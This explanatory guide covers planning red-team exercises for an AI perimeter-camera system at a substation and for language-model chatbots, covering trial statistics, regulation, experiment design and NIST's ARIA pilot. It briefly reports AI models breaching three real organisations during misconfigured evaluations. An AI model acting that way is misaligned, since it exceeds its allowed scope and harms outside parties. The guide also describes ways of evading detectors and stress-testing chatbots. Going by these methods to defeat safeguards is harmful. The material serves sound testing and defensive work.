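Good systems also often fail a short test. A system with a true detection probability of 0.95, well above the pass mark, has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. One with 0.99 passes about 75% of the time. If the team plans 46 trials and allows one miss, the 0.99 system passes about 92% of the time, so the extra 17 trials may take less work than rejecting a good system and starting again.

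The team has to choose between these plans in advance. If it plans 29 trials, gets one miss, and then extends the test to 46, passing the system if there are no more misses, a system with *p* = 0.90 has two ways to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 4.7% to about 7.2%, so the test no longer provides the stated confidence.

A red team needs far fewer trials to find a fault than to show that a system is adequate. If the first person to approach camera 14 in fog reaches the fence without an alarm, the team already has something to investigate.

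### Twenty-nine walks on one night

Staging all 29 intrusions on one foggy night, with the same volunteer walking to the fence each time, would give every walk the same fog, lamps, dirt on the glass and clothing. If these conditions make the first walk easy to detect, they will probably make the other 28 easy to detect too.

In an extreme case, the system might detect everyone on 70% of foggy nights and nobody on the other 30%, perhaps because moisture sometimes condenses inside the camera housing. Its true detection probability in fog would be 0.70, well below the pass mark. Yet a team that tested on a single night would have a 70% chance of recording 29 alarms out of 29 and wrongly concluding that the system meets the target. If the 29 trials had been independent, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 31,000.

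Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a group of related ones is equivalent to. For a total of *n* trials, with *m* on each night and a correlation of *r* between trials on the same night, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.5, 29 walks on one night are equivalent to about two independent walks, while 30 walks spread evenly over ten nights are equivalent to 15. The team can't know *r* beforehand and needs results from several nights to estimate it.

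Fog covers the substation for about 175 hours a year, and only some of those hours fall at night and within the chosen range of visibility, so collecting 29 separate nights might take years. Five nights without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the system works on at least 55% of such nights, and ten would raise that figure to 74%. A team with one winter should spread its walks over as many nights as it can, vary the volunteers and their clothing, and report the number of nights as well as the number of walks. It can also measure visibility during each walk and plot detection against it, which gives more information from a few nights than a single percentage would.

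The team also can't learn much about the other 19 cameras from walks past camera 14, because the others may have weaker lamps or dirtier glass. If the owner wants a claim about the whole fence, the team has to test a random sample of cameras or the ones that look worst.

### What an average hides

Consider a coastal depot that has more fog than the substation. The weather is clear 90% of the time, and the system then misses 2% of intrusions. It rains 6% of the time, with 10% misses, and there is fog for the remaining 4%, with 60% misses. If intrusions are spread evenly over the year, the overall miss rate is

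0.90 × 2% + 0.06 × 10% + 0.04 × 60% = 1.8% + 0.6% + 2.4% = 4.8%.

A supplier could truthfully claim 95% detection over the year, although an intruder who waits for one of the about 350 hours of fog has a 60% chance of getting past the system.

The weights in this average come from weather records, but the correct weights depend on when intruders come. If a share *s* of them wait for fog and the rest come at random, the miss rate is (1 − *s*) × 4.8% + *s* × 60%. If one intruder in four waits for fog, the miss rate is 18.6%. Nobody at the depot knows *s*, and it could change once intruders learn that the cameras are poor in fog.

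An average miss rate can also improve while the system remains just as weak in fog. If the supplier halves the misses in clear weather, the overall miss rate falls from 4.8% to 3.9%, but an intruder in fog still has a 60% chance of escaping detection. In its chapter on measurement, NIST recommends looking beyond averages across test cases for pockets of failures whose consequences could be serious. Fog at the depot is such a pocket, so it needs its own pass mark.

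Not every condition needs a pass mark of 0.90. Some conditions are too brief or unpredictable for an intruder to use, such as when a lightning flash blinds a camera. Fog hinders the intruder as well as the camera, because the intruder can't see the patrol coming. The owner can accept a lower detection probability in such cases, but should record the reason. When designing the exercise, the team also has to decide which combinations of conditions to test, such as fog with a failed lamp.

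Weather-weighted averages are much more suitable for nuisance alarms, because causes such as spiders and wet branches aren't deliberately timed to the weather. If the team knows how many alarms each kind of weather produces and how often that weather occurs, it can estimate the yearly total.

### Alarms and the rarity of intruders

Unwanted alarms need a target too, since a system that raised an alarm every ten seconds would detect every intruder. The metric is a rate, such as nuisance alarms per camera per day. If alarms arrive independently at a rate of λ per camera-day, the chance of seeing none in *T* camera-days is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 0.05 when λ*T* is about 3. A test with no alarms in *T* camera-days therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*T* per day. With one alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/*T*.

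For 20 cameras and three days without an alarm, *T* is 60 and the limit is 0.05 alarms per camera per day, or one a day for the whole site. This test is open to abuse because it is easy. The team needs only six camera-days without an alarm to show a rate below half an alarm per camera per day, and 20 cameras can supply those in about seven hours. An installer could do that on one calm afternoon, but the result would apply only to those conditions. Nuisance alarms also tend to come in groups, since one loose sack can cause dozens. The assumption of independence is therefore as doubtful here as it is for walks in fog.

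At half a nuisance alarm per camera per day, 20 cameras produce 20 × 0.5 × 365 = 3,650 nuisance alarms a year, against perhaps one intrusion. If the system detects that intrusion, only one alarm in 3,651 is real, or about 0.03%. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would hardly change this proportion, because nearly all the alarms occur when nobody is at the fence. A guard who covers one shift in five would receive a real alarm about once every five years.

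For one alarm in ten to be real, the whole site could have only nine nuisance alarms a year. To demonstrate that rate, all 20 cameras would have to run for about four months without a nuisance alarm. Few owners can expect that from outdoor cameras, so a more practical target is based on how many clips a guard can examine properly. A guard can manage the average of ten a day, but the same 3,650 alarms a year could arrive as about 100 on each of 36 windy nights. The target should therefore include a limit for the worst hour or night.

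The team must measure detection and nuisance alarms at the same settings. If it measures detection at a low confidence threshold and nuisance alarms at a high one, the two results could together describe a performance that the owner will never get. i-LIDS, a British government test scheme, avoids this by combining detections and unwanted alarms in one score.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires something close to a measurement target for systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. The article doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but a detection probability of at least 0.90 in a stated condition would seem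 to qualify.

Article 9 gives no figures or confidence level, so each provider chooses its own. Paragraph 5 offers some protection against misleading averages, because it requires the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. This can be read to mean that a provider couldn't use good results in sunshine to excuse a 60% miss rate in fog. Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Fog probably falls within that limit, because a provider can at least state the visibility below which the system becomes unreliable.

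*EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Commission will issue guidelines on paragraph 10. That paragraph lets providers combine these duties with risk management under other EU laws, so the guidelines may well leave the choice of thresholds open.

Whether a security camera is high-risk depends on where and why its owner uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for consultation in May, classifies camera systems that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, but only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The same cameras around a small operator's substation might therefore not be high-risk. Having a guard check every alarm does not change the classification.

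Other parts of the draft make the substation's position less certain. One paragraph excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which could easily describe an intruder detection system. Another example excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, not intervene, but the same is true of a fence camera. The Commission also advises considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The explicit example of perimeter cameras is the best guide to the Commission's intent, but the Commission needs to resolve the conflict in the final guidelines.

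The draft also classifies some security cameras away from power stations as high-risk. Examples are surveillance towers that detect people approaching a land border and prompt a patrol, and cameras that screen a concert audience for an aggressive mood, which the Commission treats as emotion recognition. A camera that only detects people outside an ordinary warehouse matches none of these examples.

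White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a regulation delaying several of the Act's obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules for the uses discussed here now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The earlier date was 2 August 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A substation that installs cameras in 2026 could therefore run them for years without the Act requiring any test of them in fog.

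In the United States, the corresponding federal rules apply to government agencies' own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, sets out these rules. They concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, safety or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, for the security of government facilities, or for detecting weapons in law enforcement. It doesn't cover privately owned substations or national security systems.

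Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in ways that reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world. If the agency has no access to the supplier's code, model or data, it can query the system and observe the output, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. The first method resembles a staged intrusion, in which testers need to know only whether an alarm arrived. Vought also encourages agencies to check that suppliers haven't trained their systems on the test data. The memorandum lists an AI application that "silently declines to take an action" among the sources of risk, and a missed detection fits that description.

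The American rules set no numerical pass mark and, unlike Article 9, don't require agencies to fix metrics and thresholds in advance. They do require an independent reviewer within the agency to examine the impact assessment, and a named person to sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, after which they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, temporary pilots are exempt. An owner in the US or the EU who wants a particular detection probability in fog therefore has to specify it in the contract.

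### Do the numbers give false precision?

The pass mark of 0.90 may be much less exact than it looks, because it depends heavily on the owner's guess of one attempted intrusion a year, and nobody knows the true rate. If there is one attempt every two years, the same tolerance of one failure in five years requires a detection probability of only 0.67. If there are two attempts a year, it requires 1.00, which no system can guarantee.

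The confidence level doesn't remove this uncertainty. It accounts only for chance variation among trials like those the team ran, not for any difference between a volunteer in a reflective jacket and a thief who has studied the site. A published pass mark can also distort behaviour, because a supplier who knows that the test uses upright walkers in fog with 150 to 200 metres' visibility may tune the system for that case and let it get worse in others.

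These are good reasons to distrust the threshold's second decimal place, but not to do without a threshold. An owner who asks only for "reliable detection in fog" will have to decide, after paying for the cameras and seeing the result, whether four misses in 50 are acceptable. A number fixed beforehand gives people something definite to dispute. Anyone who expects two attempts a year can redo the calculation and find that better cameras alone can't meet the owner's tolerance while the guard mishandles one alarm in ten. The owner would then have to improve the guard's work or accept more risk.

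The team can present its results without exaggerating their accuracy. "Twenty-nine alarms from 29 walks, on four nights, with visibility between 160 and 190 metres" is more informative than "at least 90% detection" because readers can judge how widely the result applies. NIST suggests assessing how well measurements from one context apply to others. The red team can keep some conditions secret and include people who crawl or carry a sheet of cardboard, to discourage suppliers from tuning their systems to the test.

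For some entries on the map, such as how likely an intruder is to crawl, the team would have to invent a probability, and leaving the entry blank would be better. NIST accepts qualitative as well as quantitative measures of performance, so the team can still test a risk it can't put a number on. For the risk that a camera gets moved, the team could turn one camera by two degrees without telling the guards and see whether anyone notices within a day. A single trial can't give a failure rate, but if nobody notices, the owner knows that the site needs a routine check of the camera views.

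## Designing and running the exercise

The substation's team now has a map of possible failures and targets for the ones it intends to measure. To run the exercise, it has to write instructions that volunteers can follow in the dark, decide which conditions to combine, and keep records that somebody else can check. It should also leave time to try things that nobody put on the map.

### From map entry to scenario

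The team begins with its three high-priority entries: fog, the crawling intruder and the overloaded guard. Because its priorities are partly guesses, the team may add an entry that takes little effort to test, such as the moved camera. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for organisers to answer before they start, such as why they chose a particular weakness over others.

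Each chosen entry becomes a scenario, which states who does what, under which condition, and what counts as failure.

| Map entry | Who does what | Condition | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | A volunteer walks from a marker ten metres outside the fence and touches the fence | Night, lamps lit, visibility 150 to 200 metres | No alarm on the guard's screen within ten seconds of the touch |
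| Crawling intruder | A volunteer in dark clothing takes the same route flat on the stomach | Night, lamps lit, clear air | No alarm on the guard's screen within ten seconds of the touch |
| Overloaded guard | One volunteer shakes a branch in front of camera 3 every two minutes for an hour, then another walks to the fence at camera 14 | Clear night, one guard on duty | The guard does not send a patrol within two minutes of camera 14's alarm |
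| Moved camera | A technician turns camera 14 by two degrees | Any day | Nobody reports it within a day |

Details such as "flat on the stomach" matter because without them one volunteer might crawl on hands and knees and another on elbows, and the team couldn't compare the results.

### The exercise's own entry on the map

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. People outside the tests suffered the kind of harm that such tests are meant to help prevent. The risk map therefore needs an entry for the exercise itself, with causes, consequences and safeguards.

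At the substation, a volunteer could touch live equipment, or a patrol could mistake a volunteer for a thief and hurt him. A burglar could arrive the same night, and a guard who knows about the exercise might ignore the alarm. After the last walk, a technician could forget to unmute a camera. If the team also tests the computer network, one wrong connection could give a test program access to the real controls.

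Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend that AI red teams adopt "rules of engagement" from computer security. The organisation that hosts the exercise and the red team agree beforehand on the scope, the kind of opponent to imitate, legal protection for the testers, and lines they must not cross. The substation's rules might include these:

- Volunteers stay outside the fence, carry a radio and a signed letter, and stop when anyone calls a halt.
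- The patrol and the local police know the dates.
- A second guard, who has the timetable, watches the whole site for real intruders.
- A technician saves all settings beforehand and restores them afterwards, and a colleague checks the result.
- Before a network test, somebody who did not build the test set-up tries to reach the live network from it and confirms that this is impossible.

The guard on duty shouldn't know which night a trial will take place, because he would then be unusually alert. His manager can tell all the guards that there will be trials sometime that month.

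The exercise also needs a leader, volunteers, a recorder, and a safety officer who can stop it without asking anyone. One person may hold two roles on a small site, but the safety officer shouldn't also be responsible for finishing on time. The supplier's staff shouldn't decide which attempts count as misses. *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, quotes Mikel Rodriguez, who goes further and argues that an AI red team should not be part of any single agency or company. Few substation owners could arrange that, but most could hire testers who have no stake in the sale.

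Feffer and colleagues observe that a company's own team may never recommend a drastic step, such as withholding a product, while outsiders may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. The owner can reduce this problem by deciding before the exercise what will happen if the system fails. For example, foot patrols might continue on foggy nights until the system passes.

### Ground truth and the log

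To score the system, the team needs ground truth, a record of what really happened, which should not come from the system under test. The recorder can note the time of each touch, and a separate camera near the fence can confirm it. All the clocks have to agree. Under the ten-second rule, an alarm that arrives 12 seconds after the touch is a miss. But if the recorder's watch runs four seconds ahead of the server's clock, the log will show a delay of eight seconds, and the team will score the miss as a detection.

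The log needs a line for every attempt, including those that produced an alarm and those the team abandoned. Each line records the volunteer, clothing, route, measured visibility, lamp and lens condition, software version, settings, time of touch, time of alarm, and what the guard did. Without the successful detections, readers can't tell whether four misses occurred in five attempts or 500.

Discarding attempts after the results are known can inflate the detection rate. Suppose the system misses four of 50 intrusions, and someone then remembers that those four volunteers stumbled. Excluding their attempts raises the rate from 92% to 100%. The recorder should therefore decide whether each attempt was valid before learning whether it triggered an alarm.

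The volunteers know things that the instruments don't record. NIST's (2025) report on a pilot of its own testing programme includes a questionnaire for red-teamers about how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort these took, whether they changed their strategy, and whether they caused any harmful result outside the planned scenario. The substation's volunteers could answer much the same questions at the end of each night.

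### Nine runs instead of 81

The scenarios so far vary one or two things at a time, but on a real night there may be fog, a dead lamp and dirty glass at once. Suppose the team picks four factors and gives each three levels:

- air: clear, mist or fog;
- lamps: all lit, the nearest one out, or all out;
- front glass: clean, dusty or wet;
- movement: walking, running or crawling.

Four factors (air, lamps, glass and movement) with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but the team can cover every pair of levels from different factors, such as fog with crawling or dusty glass with running, in nine runs. *Taguchi's Orthogonal Arrays Are Classical Designs of Experiments* (Kacker, Lagergren and Filliben, 1991) shows how to build such a plan. The team numbers the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2 and lists the nine combinations of air and lamps. In each run, the glass level is the air number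 plus the lamp number, and the movement level is twice the air number plus the lamp number. If a sum is 3 or more, the team uses its remainder after division by 3.

| Run | Air | Lamps | Front glass | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | All lit | Clean | Walking |
| 2 | Clear | Nearest out | Dusty | Running |
| 3 | Clear | All out | Wet | Crawling |
| 4 | Mist | All lit | Dusty | Crawling |
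| 5 | Mist | Nearest out | Wet | Walking |
| 6 | Mist | All out | Clean | Running |
| 7 | Fog | All lit | Wet | Running |
| 8 | Fog | Nearest out | Clean | Crawling |
| 9 | Fog | All out | Dusty | Walking |

In run 6, for example, air is 1 and lamps are 2. The glass is 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves 0 (clean), and the movement is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which leaves 1 (running). Any plan needs at least nine runs, because air and lamps alone form nine pairs and each run contains only one.

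Kacker and colleagues point out that the left-hand columns change least often, so experimenters can save money by putting the factors that are hardest to vary there. Air comes first in this plan because the team can't control the weather. The team needs one clear night, one misty night and one foggy night, but runs on the same night will also share that night's other conditions.

If run 8 produces a miss, the team doesn't yet know which factors caused it. The team should repeat the run to see whether the miss recurs, then change one factor at a time, first relighting the lamp and then having the volunteer walk.

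### What pair coverage misses

If the system missed people only when they crawled in fog while the front glass was wet, all nine runs would produce alarms, because none combines all three conditions. Run 8 has crawling in fog but clean glass, run 7 has fog and wet glass but a running volunteer, and run 3 has crawling and wet glass but clear air. There are 108 possible combinations of levels from three of the four factors, and the plan covers 36 of them. Covering them all would take 27 runs.

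NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and nearly all involved no more than six. NIST concludes that testing pairs of parameters isn't enough and that testing all combinations of four to six can provide very strong assurance. This saves a great deal of work in a program with dozens of settings, but the substation has only four factors, so covering every combination of four means running all 81 cases.

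It is also unclear how well a rule drawn from conventional software applies to neural networks. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes a small experiment that tested an object detector on sets covering all pairs, triples or quadruples of chosen categories. None of these sets reproduced the developer's quality figures. The paper concludes that such sets never will, which is more than one experiment can show. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that a covering plan gives a rare combination the same weight as a common one. Seven alarms in the nine runs would therefore not mean that the substation's detection probability is 78%. The plan is meant for looking for failures, and the measurement target still needs its own repeated trials.

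### Searching for failures

A grid of evenly spaced tests puts most of its runs far from the point where the system starts to fail. Suppose the team wants to know how thick fog must be before the system misses a walker, and can simulate fog on stored video. Testing every visibility from 100 to 420 metres in steps of five metres takes 65 runs. If the system fails at 100 metres and succeeds at 420, the team can instead test the midpoint, 260 metres, and keep the half of the range in which the result changes. Six halvings reduce the range from 320 metres to five, so the search takes eight runs, including the two at the ends. This method works only if detection gets steadily worse as the fog thickens.

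With several factors, the search needs a number that indicates how close the system came to failing. The margin *g*, the time allowed for an alarm minus the time it took, will do. An automated search might proceed like this:

1. Run a few widely spaced settings, such as the nine in the table.
2. Take the one with the smallest margin and change it slightly.
3. Keep the change if *g* falls, and try another if it rises.
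4. Stop when *g* drops below zero, which is a failure, then start again from a different place.

Testing every combination of ten settings for each of four factors would take 10,000 runs, whereas a search may find failures within a few hundred. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses covering plans for factors with distinct levels and an automated search for those that vary continuously.

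A search can get stuck near the first failure it finds, and it can't show that no others exist. The owner also can't use it to estimate how often failures occur, because it concentrates on the worst conditions. It is usually too slow for live trials at the fence, but the team can apply the same idea by hand and make each night's attempts harder where the last alarm came late.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much different testing shortcuts miss. They studied four AI models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they combined five kinds of image damage, such as blur, with five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each question, so they could check what a smaller test would have found.

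For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed under each kind of damage alone failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on those questions failed, so the average barely showed the problem. Testing only the strongest version of each combination would also have missed failures, because 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed all 25 of those tests failed at some other combination of strengths. Similarly, a team that tests only in the worst weather could miss failures that occur in milder conditions.

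Wan and Wang then gave each method a budget of 25 tests per question and counted how many of the vulnerable questions it exposed in the two Qwen models:

| Method | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% to 44% |
| Plans that cover all pairs | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% to 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

The learned order found most of the failures with a sixteenth of the full grid, but it relied on earlier tests that would have taken more than 300,000 queries to collect afresh. These models answer questions rather than detect intruders, so the percentages won't carry over to security cameras, though the general approach probably will. Failures at camera 14, or with the previous version of the detector, are a sensible guide to what the team should try first at the other cameras.

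### A scripted phase and an open phase

All these methods select from factors that somebody has already listed, so an exercise should have two phases. In the scripted phase, the team runs the scenarios from the map exactly as written so it can count the results and compare them with the targets. In the open phase, volunteers get a goal and the safety rules, and use any method they like.

A trial with US Marines, described in former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, shows why the open phase matters. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot that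 carried it without being detected. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked up behind fir branches. *The AI Battlefield* (2023), an account of the book from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the somersaulting distance as 300 yards.

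The story depends on Root's recollection, and eight people using different tricks can't establish a detection rate. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. But the trial shows how a scripted test can miss a failure. The six days of data collection had covered walking, so the system would probably have done well on a test made up of more walks. A careful risk map might have included an entry for people who don't look like upright walkers, but probably not one for somersaults, which the Marines came up with given only a clear goal, a day, and permission to be silly.

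Feffer and colleagues found that vague instructions can keep organisers from steering testers towards their favourite problems, but can also produce findings with little relevance to real use. When time was short, some testers kept returning to one kind of attack because it worked easily. The substation's open phase could therefore require volunteers to write down a trick once it has worked twice, then try something else. At least one volunteer should never have seen the risk map.

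The team must score the scripted and open phases separately. Volunteers in the open phase choose methods they expect to work, so adding their successes to the scripted results would make the detection probability meaningless. Nobody should adjust the system until both phases are over, because the scripted results would then describe an earlier version of it. If there is no fog for two weeks, the volunteers can use the clear nights for open attempts.

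### From findings back to the map

When the exercise ends, the team rates each failure by how reliably it can reproduce it, how much effort and knowledge an intruder would need, how much of the fence it affects, and whether a guard would notice. For example, a cardboard box that gets an intruder past any camera nine times out of ten ranks above a single missed detection through wet glass.

Each new failure then gets its own row on the map. For the box, the failure mode is "no alarm for a person whose outline is hidden". The failure starts at the detector, and an intruder can trigger it at any time. The box moves from the open phase to the script in the next exercise, so its row needs a measurement target before then. If testing a row produces no failures, the row stays on the map with the date and conditions of the test, because a software update could bring the failure back.

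Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, fix the ones that matter most, and verify that the fixes don't introduce new problems. Otherwise, they write, red-teaming is merely a performance. Some findings have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have spent over a decade studying images designed to fool classifiers, with little progress, and they recommend layers of protection that don't depend on a perfect model. If the supplier trains the substation's detector on cardboard boxes, an intruder can try a wheelie bin as a disguise instead. A vibration sensor on the fence would make both disguises much less useful.

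The report to the owner should give the rules, the number of attempts in each phase, the failures with their ratings, the cost, and the map entries the team knowingly left untested. Burglars could also use the report, so the owner will want to restrict the details. The supplier should still receive them, since other customers may have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let people extract training data from language models. OpenAI fixed it after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

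### Does a map only confirm what people already know?

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that a team working from a map will find fog failures because it went looking for them. Every scripted scenario begins with something that somebody imagined, and a long list of completed tests can make an owner forget that only a few people thought of everything on it.

But a team can know that a failure is possible without knowing whether it happens. Before the exercise, the substation's team suspected that fog and crawling would cause trouble, but it did not know whether the system would miss one crawling person in 50 or every one. Wan and Wang's testers knew all ten kinds of damage in advance but could not have predicted which questions would fail under which combinations of damage.

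The objection is right about surprises, so the open phase shouldn't be cut first when money runs short. The owner can also check whether the map is improving by counting the open-phase failures that had no matching entry. Several such failures mean the map was poor. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because the map may be thorough or the volunteers may have been unimaginative. Bringing in new volunteers next time would help show which.

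Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should begin when people first propose a system, and should include asking whether AI is needed at all. By the time volunteers test camera 14 by crawling towards it, the owner has bought 20 cameras. The same people could have examined the plan a year earlier and asked why a site with regular fog was going to rely on visible light.

### Is red-teaming theatre?

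Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises on language models, most run by the companies that built the models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should do it, or how to judge the result. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. The organisers published examples of that behaviour for only half of the exercises.

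The six cases came from public reports, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Developers may also have fixed the problems before release, so a release after red-teaming doesn't prove the exercise was theatre. Feffer and colleagues don't want to abandon red-teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Sinha and colleagues propose rules of engagement that directly address the complaint about scope, but the two papers are not independent, because Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both. The rules require the parties to state what they are testing and who must act on the findings. But the host helps to set the scope, and an owner who knows that the guards are overworked could exclude them from the exercise.

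Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole system from its conception to its retirement, which would make that omission harder. But such a broad scope may make the exercise less clear, because a team responsible for examining everything can easily end up with no definite test to pass or fail. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. Neither paper reports a trial comparing its approach with less organised red-teaming.

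A risk map with measurement targets avoids much of the vagueness, because it includes the guard and defines each failure in advance. But even with excellent records, the exercise is just for show if the owner won't change the cameras, settings or patrols whatever the results.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, describes three levels of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its developer claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. At the substation, these would correspond roughly to running the detector on stored clips, staging intrusions, and watching the system and its guards over a few weeks of normal operation.

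In the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven chatbots. Each attempted at least one of three harmless tasks that represented more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, red-teamers tried to make the chatbot reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, they tried to get recipes that broke a user's dietary restrictions, which represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, they tried to get confident but false travel advice. Field testers used the same chatbots simply to plan a meal or a trip.

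NIST also counted it as a failure if a chatbot withheld information it should have given. Otherwise, a chatbot could pass by refusing every request.

Annotators assessed whether a chatbot had broken its rules in 508 conversations. Of the calibrated judgements, 49 were yes and 218 were no, or about 18% yes. Of the uncalibrated ones, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 334 had no clear answer, so 29% of the clear answers were yes. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. But even with rules as simple as "no spoilers", deciding what counts as a failure took considerable work.

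NIST published example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, where higher means more risk. The table gives the scores based on annotators' judgements alone, because only red-teaming and field testing also included users' opinions.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
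| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another, but each application's results differed between levels. Application A looked nearly faultless on fixed prompts and much worse when people interacted with it, while application C did worst on the fixed prompts. These examples come from a small pilot and don't show which level best predicts harm, but they suggest that an owner who relies on one level could get a result that looks too good or too bad.

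Red-teaming findings can go unpublished, as reportedly happened after a two-day ARIA event in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers there found 139 new ways to break AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

### Using the procedure on language models

The same procedure works for a language model, with a different risk map. NIST's generative AI profile, published in 2024, lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), loss of data privacy, and harmful bias. An organisation can start by rewriting each risk on this list to fit its own system. For a railway company's chatbot, confabulation might become "tells a wheelchair user that a station has a lift when it has none".

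The scenario then needs a person, a condition and a definition of failure. For a chatbot, conditions comparable to fog and dirty glass include misspelt questions, a less widely spoken language, a very long conversation, or an outdated timetable in its database. The same nine-run plan can cover four such factors at three levels each. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the team should repeat each run and log every answer.

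*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes work at Microsoft, supports testing the complete product in this way. Microsoft's red team organises its operations around a fixed scheme for describing threats, and it tests models and also imitates real attacks on whole systems. For the railway chatbot, the whole system would include the timetable database and the staff who correct it.

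Ground truth can be harder to establish for a system that produces text than for a camera watching a fence. Anyone can check whether a station has a lift, but people disagree about what counts as hateful or dangerous text. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks of this disputed kind. Before an exercise on such risks begins, the team has to define failure in writing, with examples, and have at least two people independently judge a sample of answers.

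Attempts take little time or effort here, so automated search is much more practical than at the substation. Some teams have one language model write thousands of hostile prompts for another and use a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. Feffer and colleagues note that such classifiers learn from existing collections of offensive text, which cover only certain kinds of harm. The railway's team should therefore also read a random sample of the replies the classifier passed as harmless.

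## How weather and other conditions make a camera detector fail

The substation's risk map gives fog a high priority, and fog's effect on a picture is the easiest to calculate. Fog removes some of the light coming from the person and scatters other light into the camera. Most of the other conditions here do only one of these.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between a person and the camera. They also scatter light from the sky and from lamps into that path. The standard model gives the brightness of each pixel as

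*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*).

- *I* is the brightness the camera records.
- *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air.
- *t* is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that gets through.
- *A* is the airlight, the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it.
- *β* is the scattering coefficient, which describes how much light the fog removes per metre.
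- *d* is the distance to the object in metres.

A detector needs a difference in brightness between the person and whatever is just behind them. Both are at nearly the same distance, so the airlight term is the same for both and cancels when their brightnesses are subtracted, leaving the clear-air difference multiplied by *t*.

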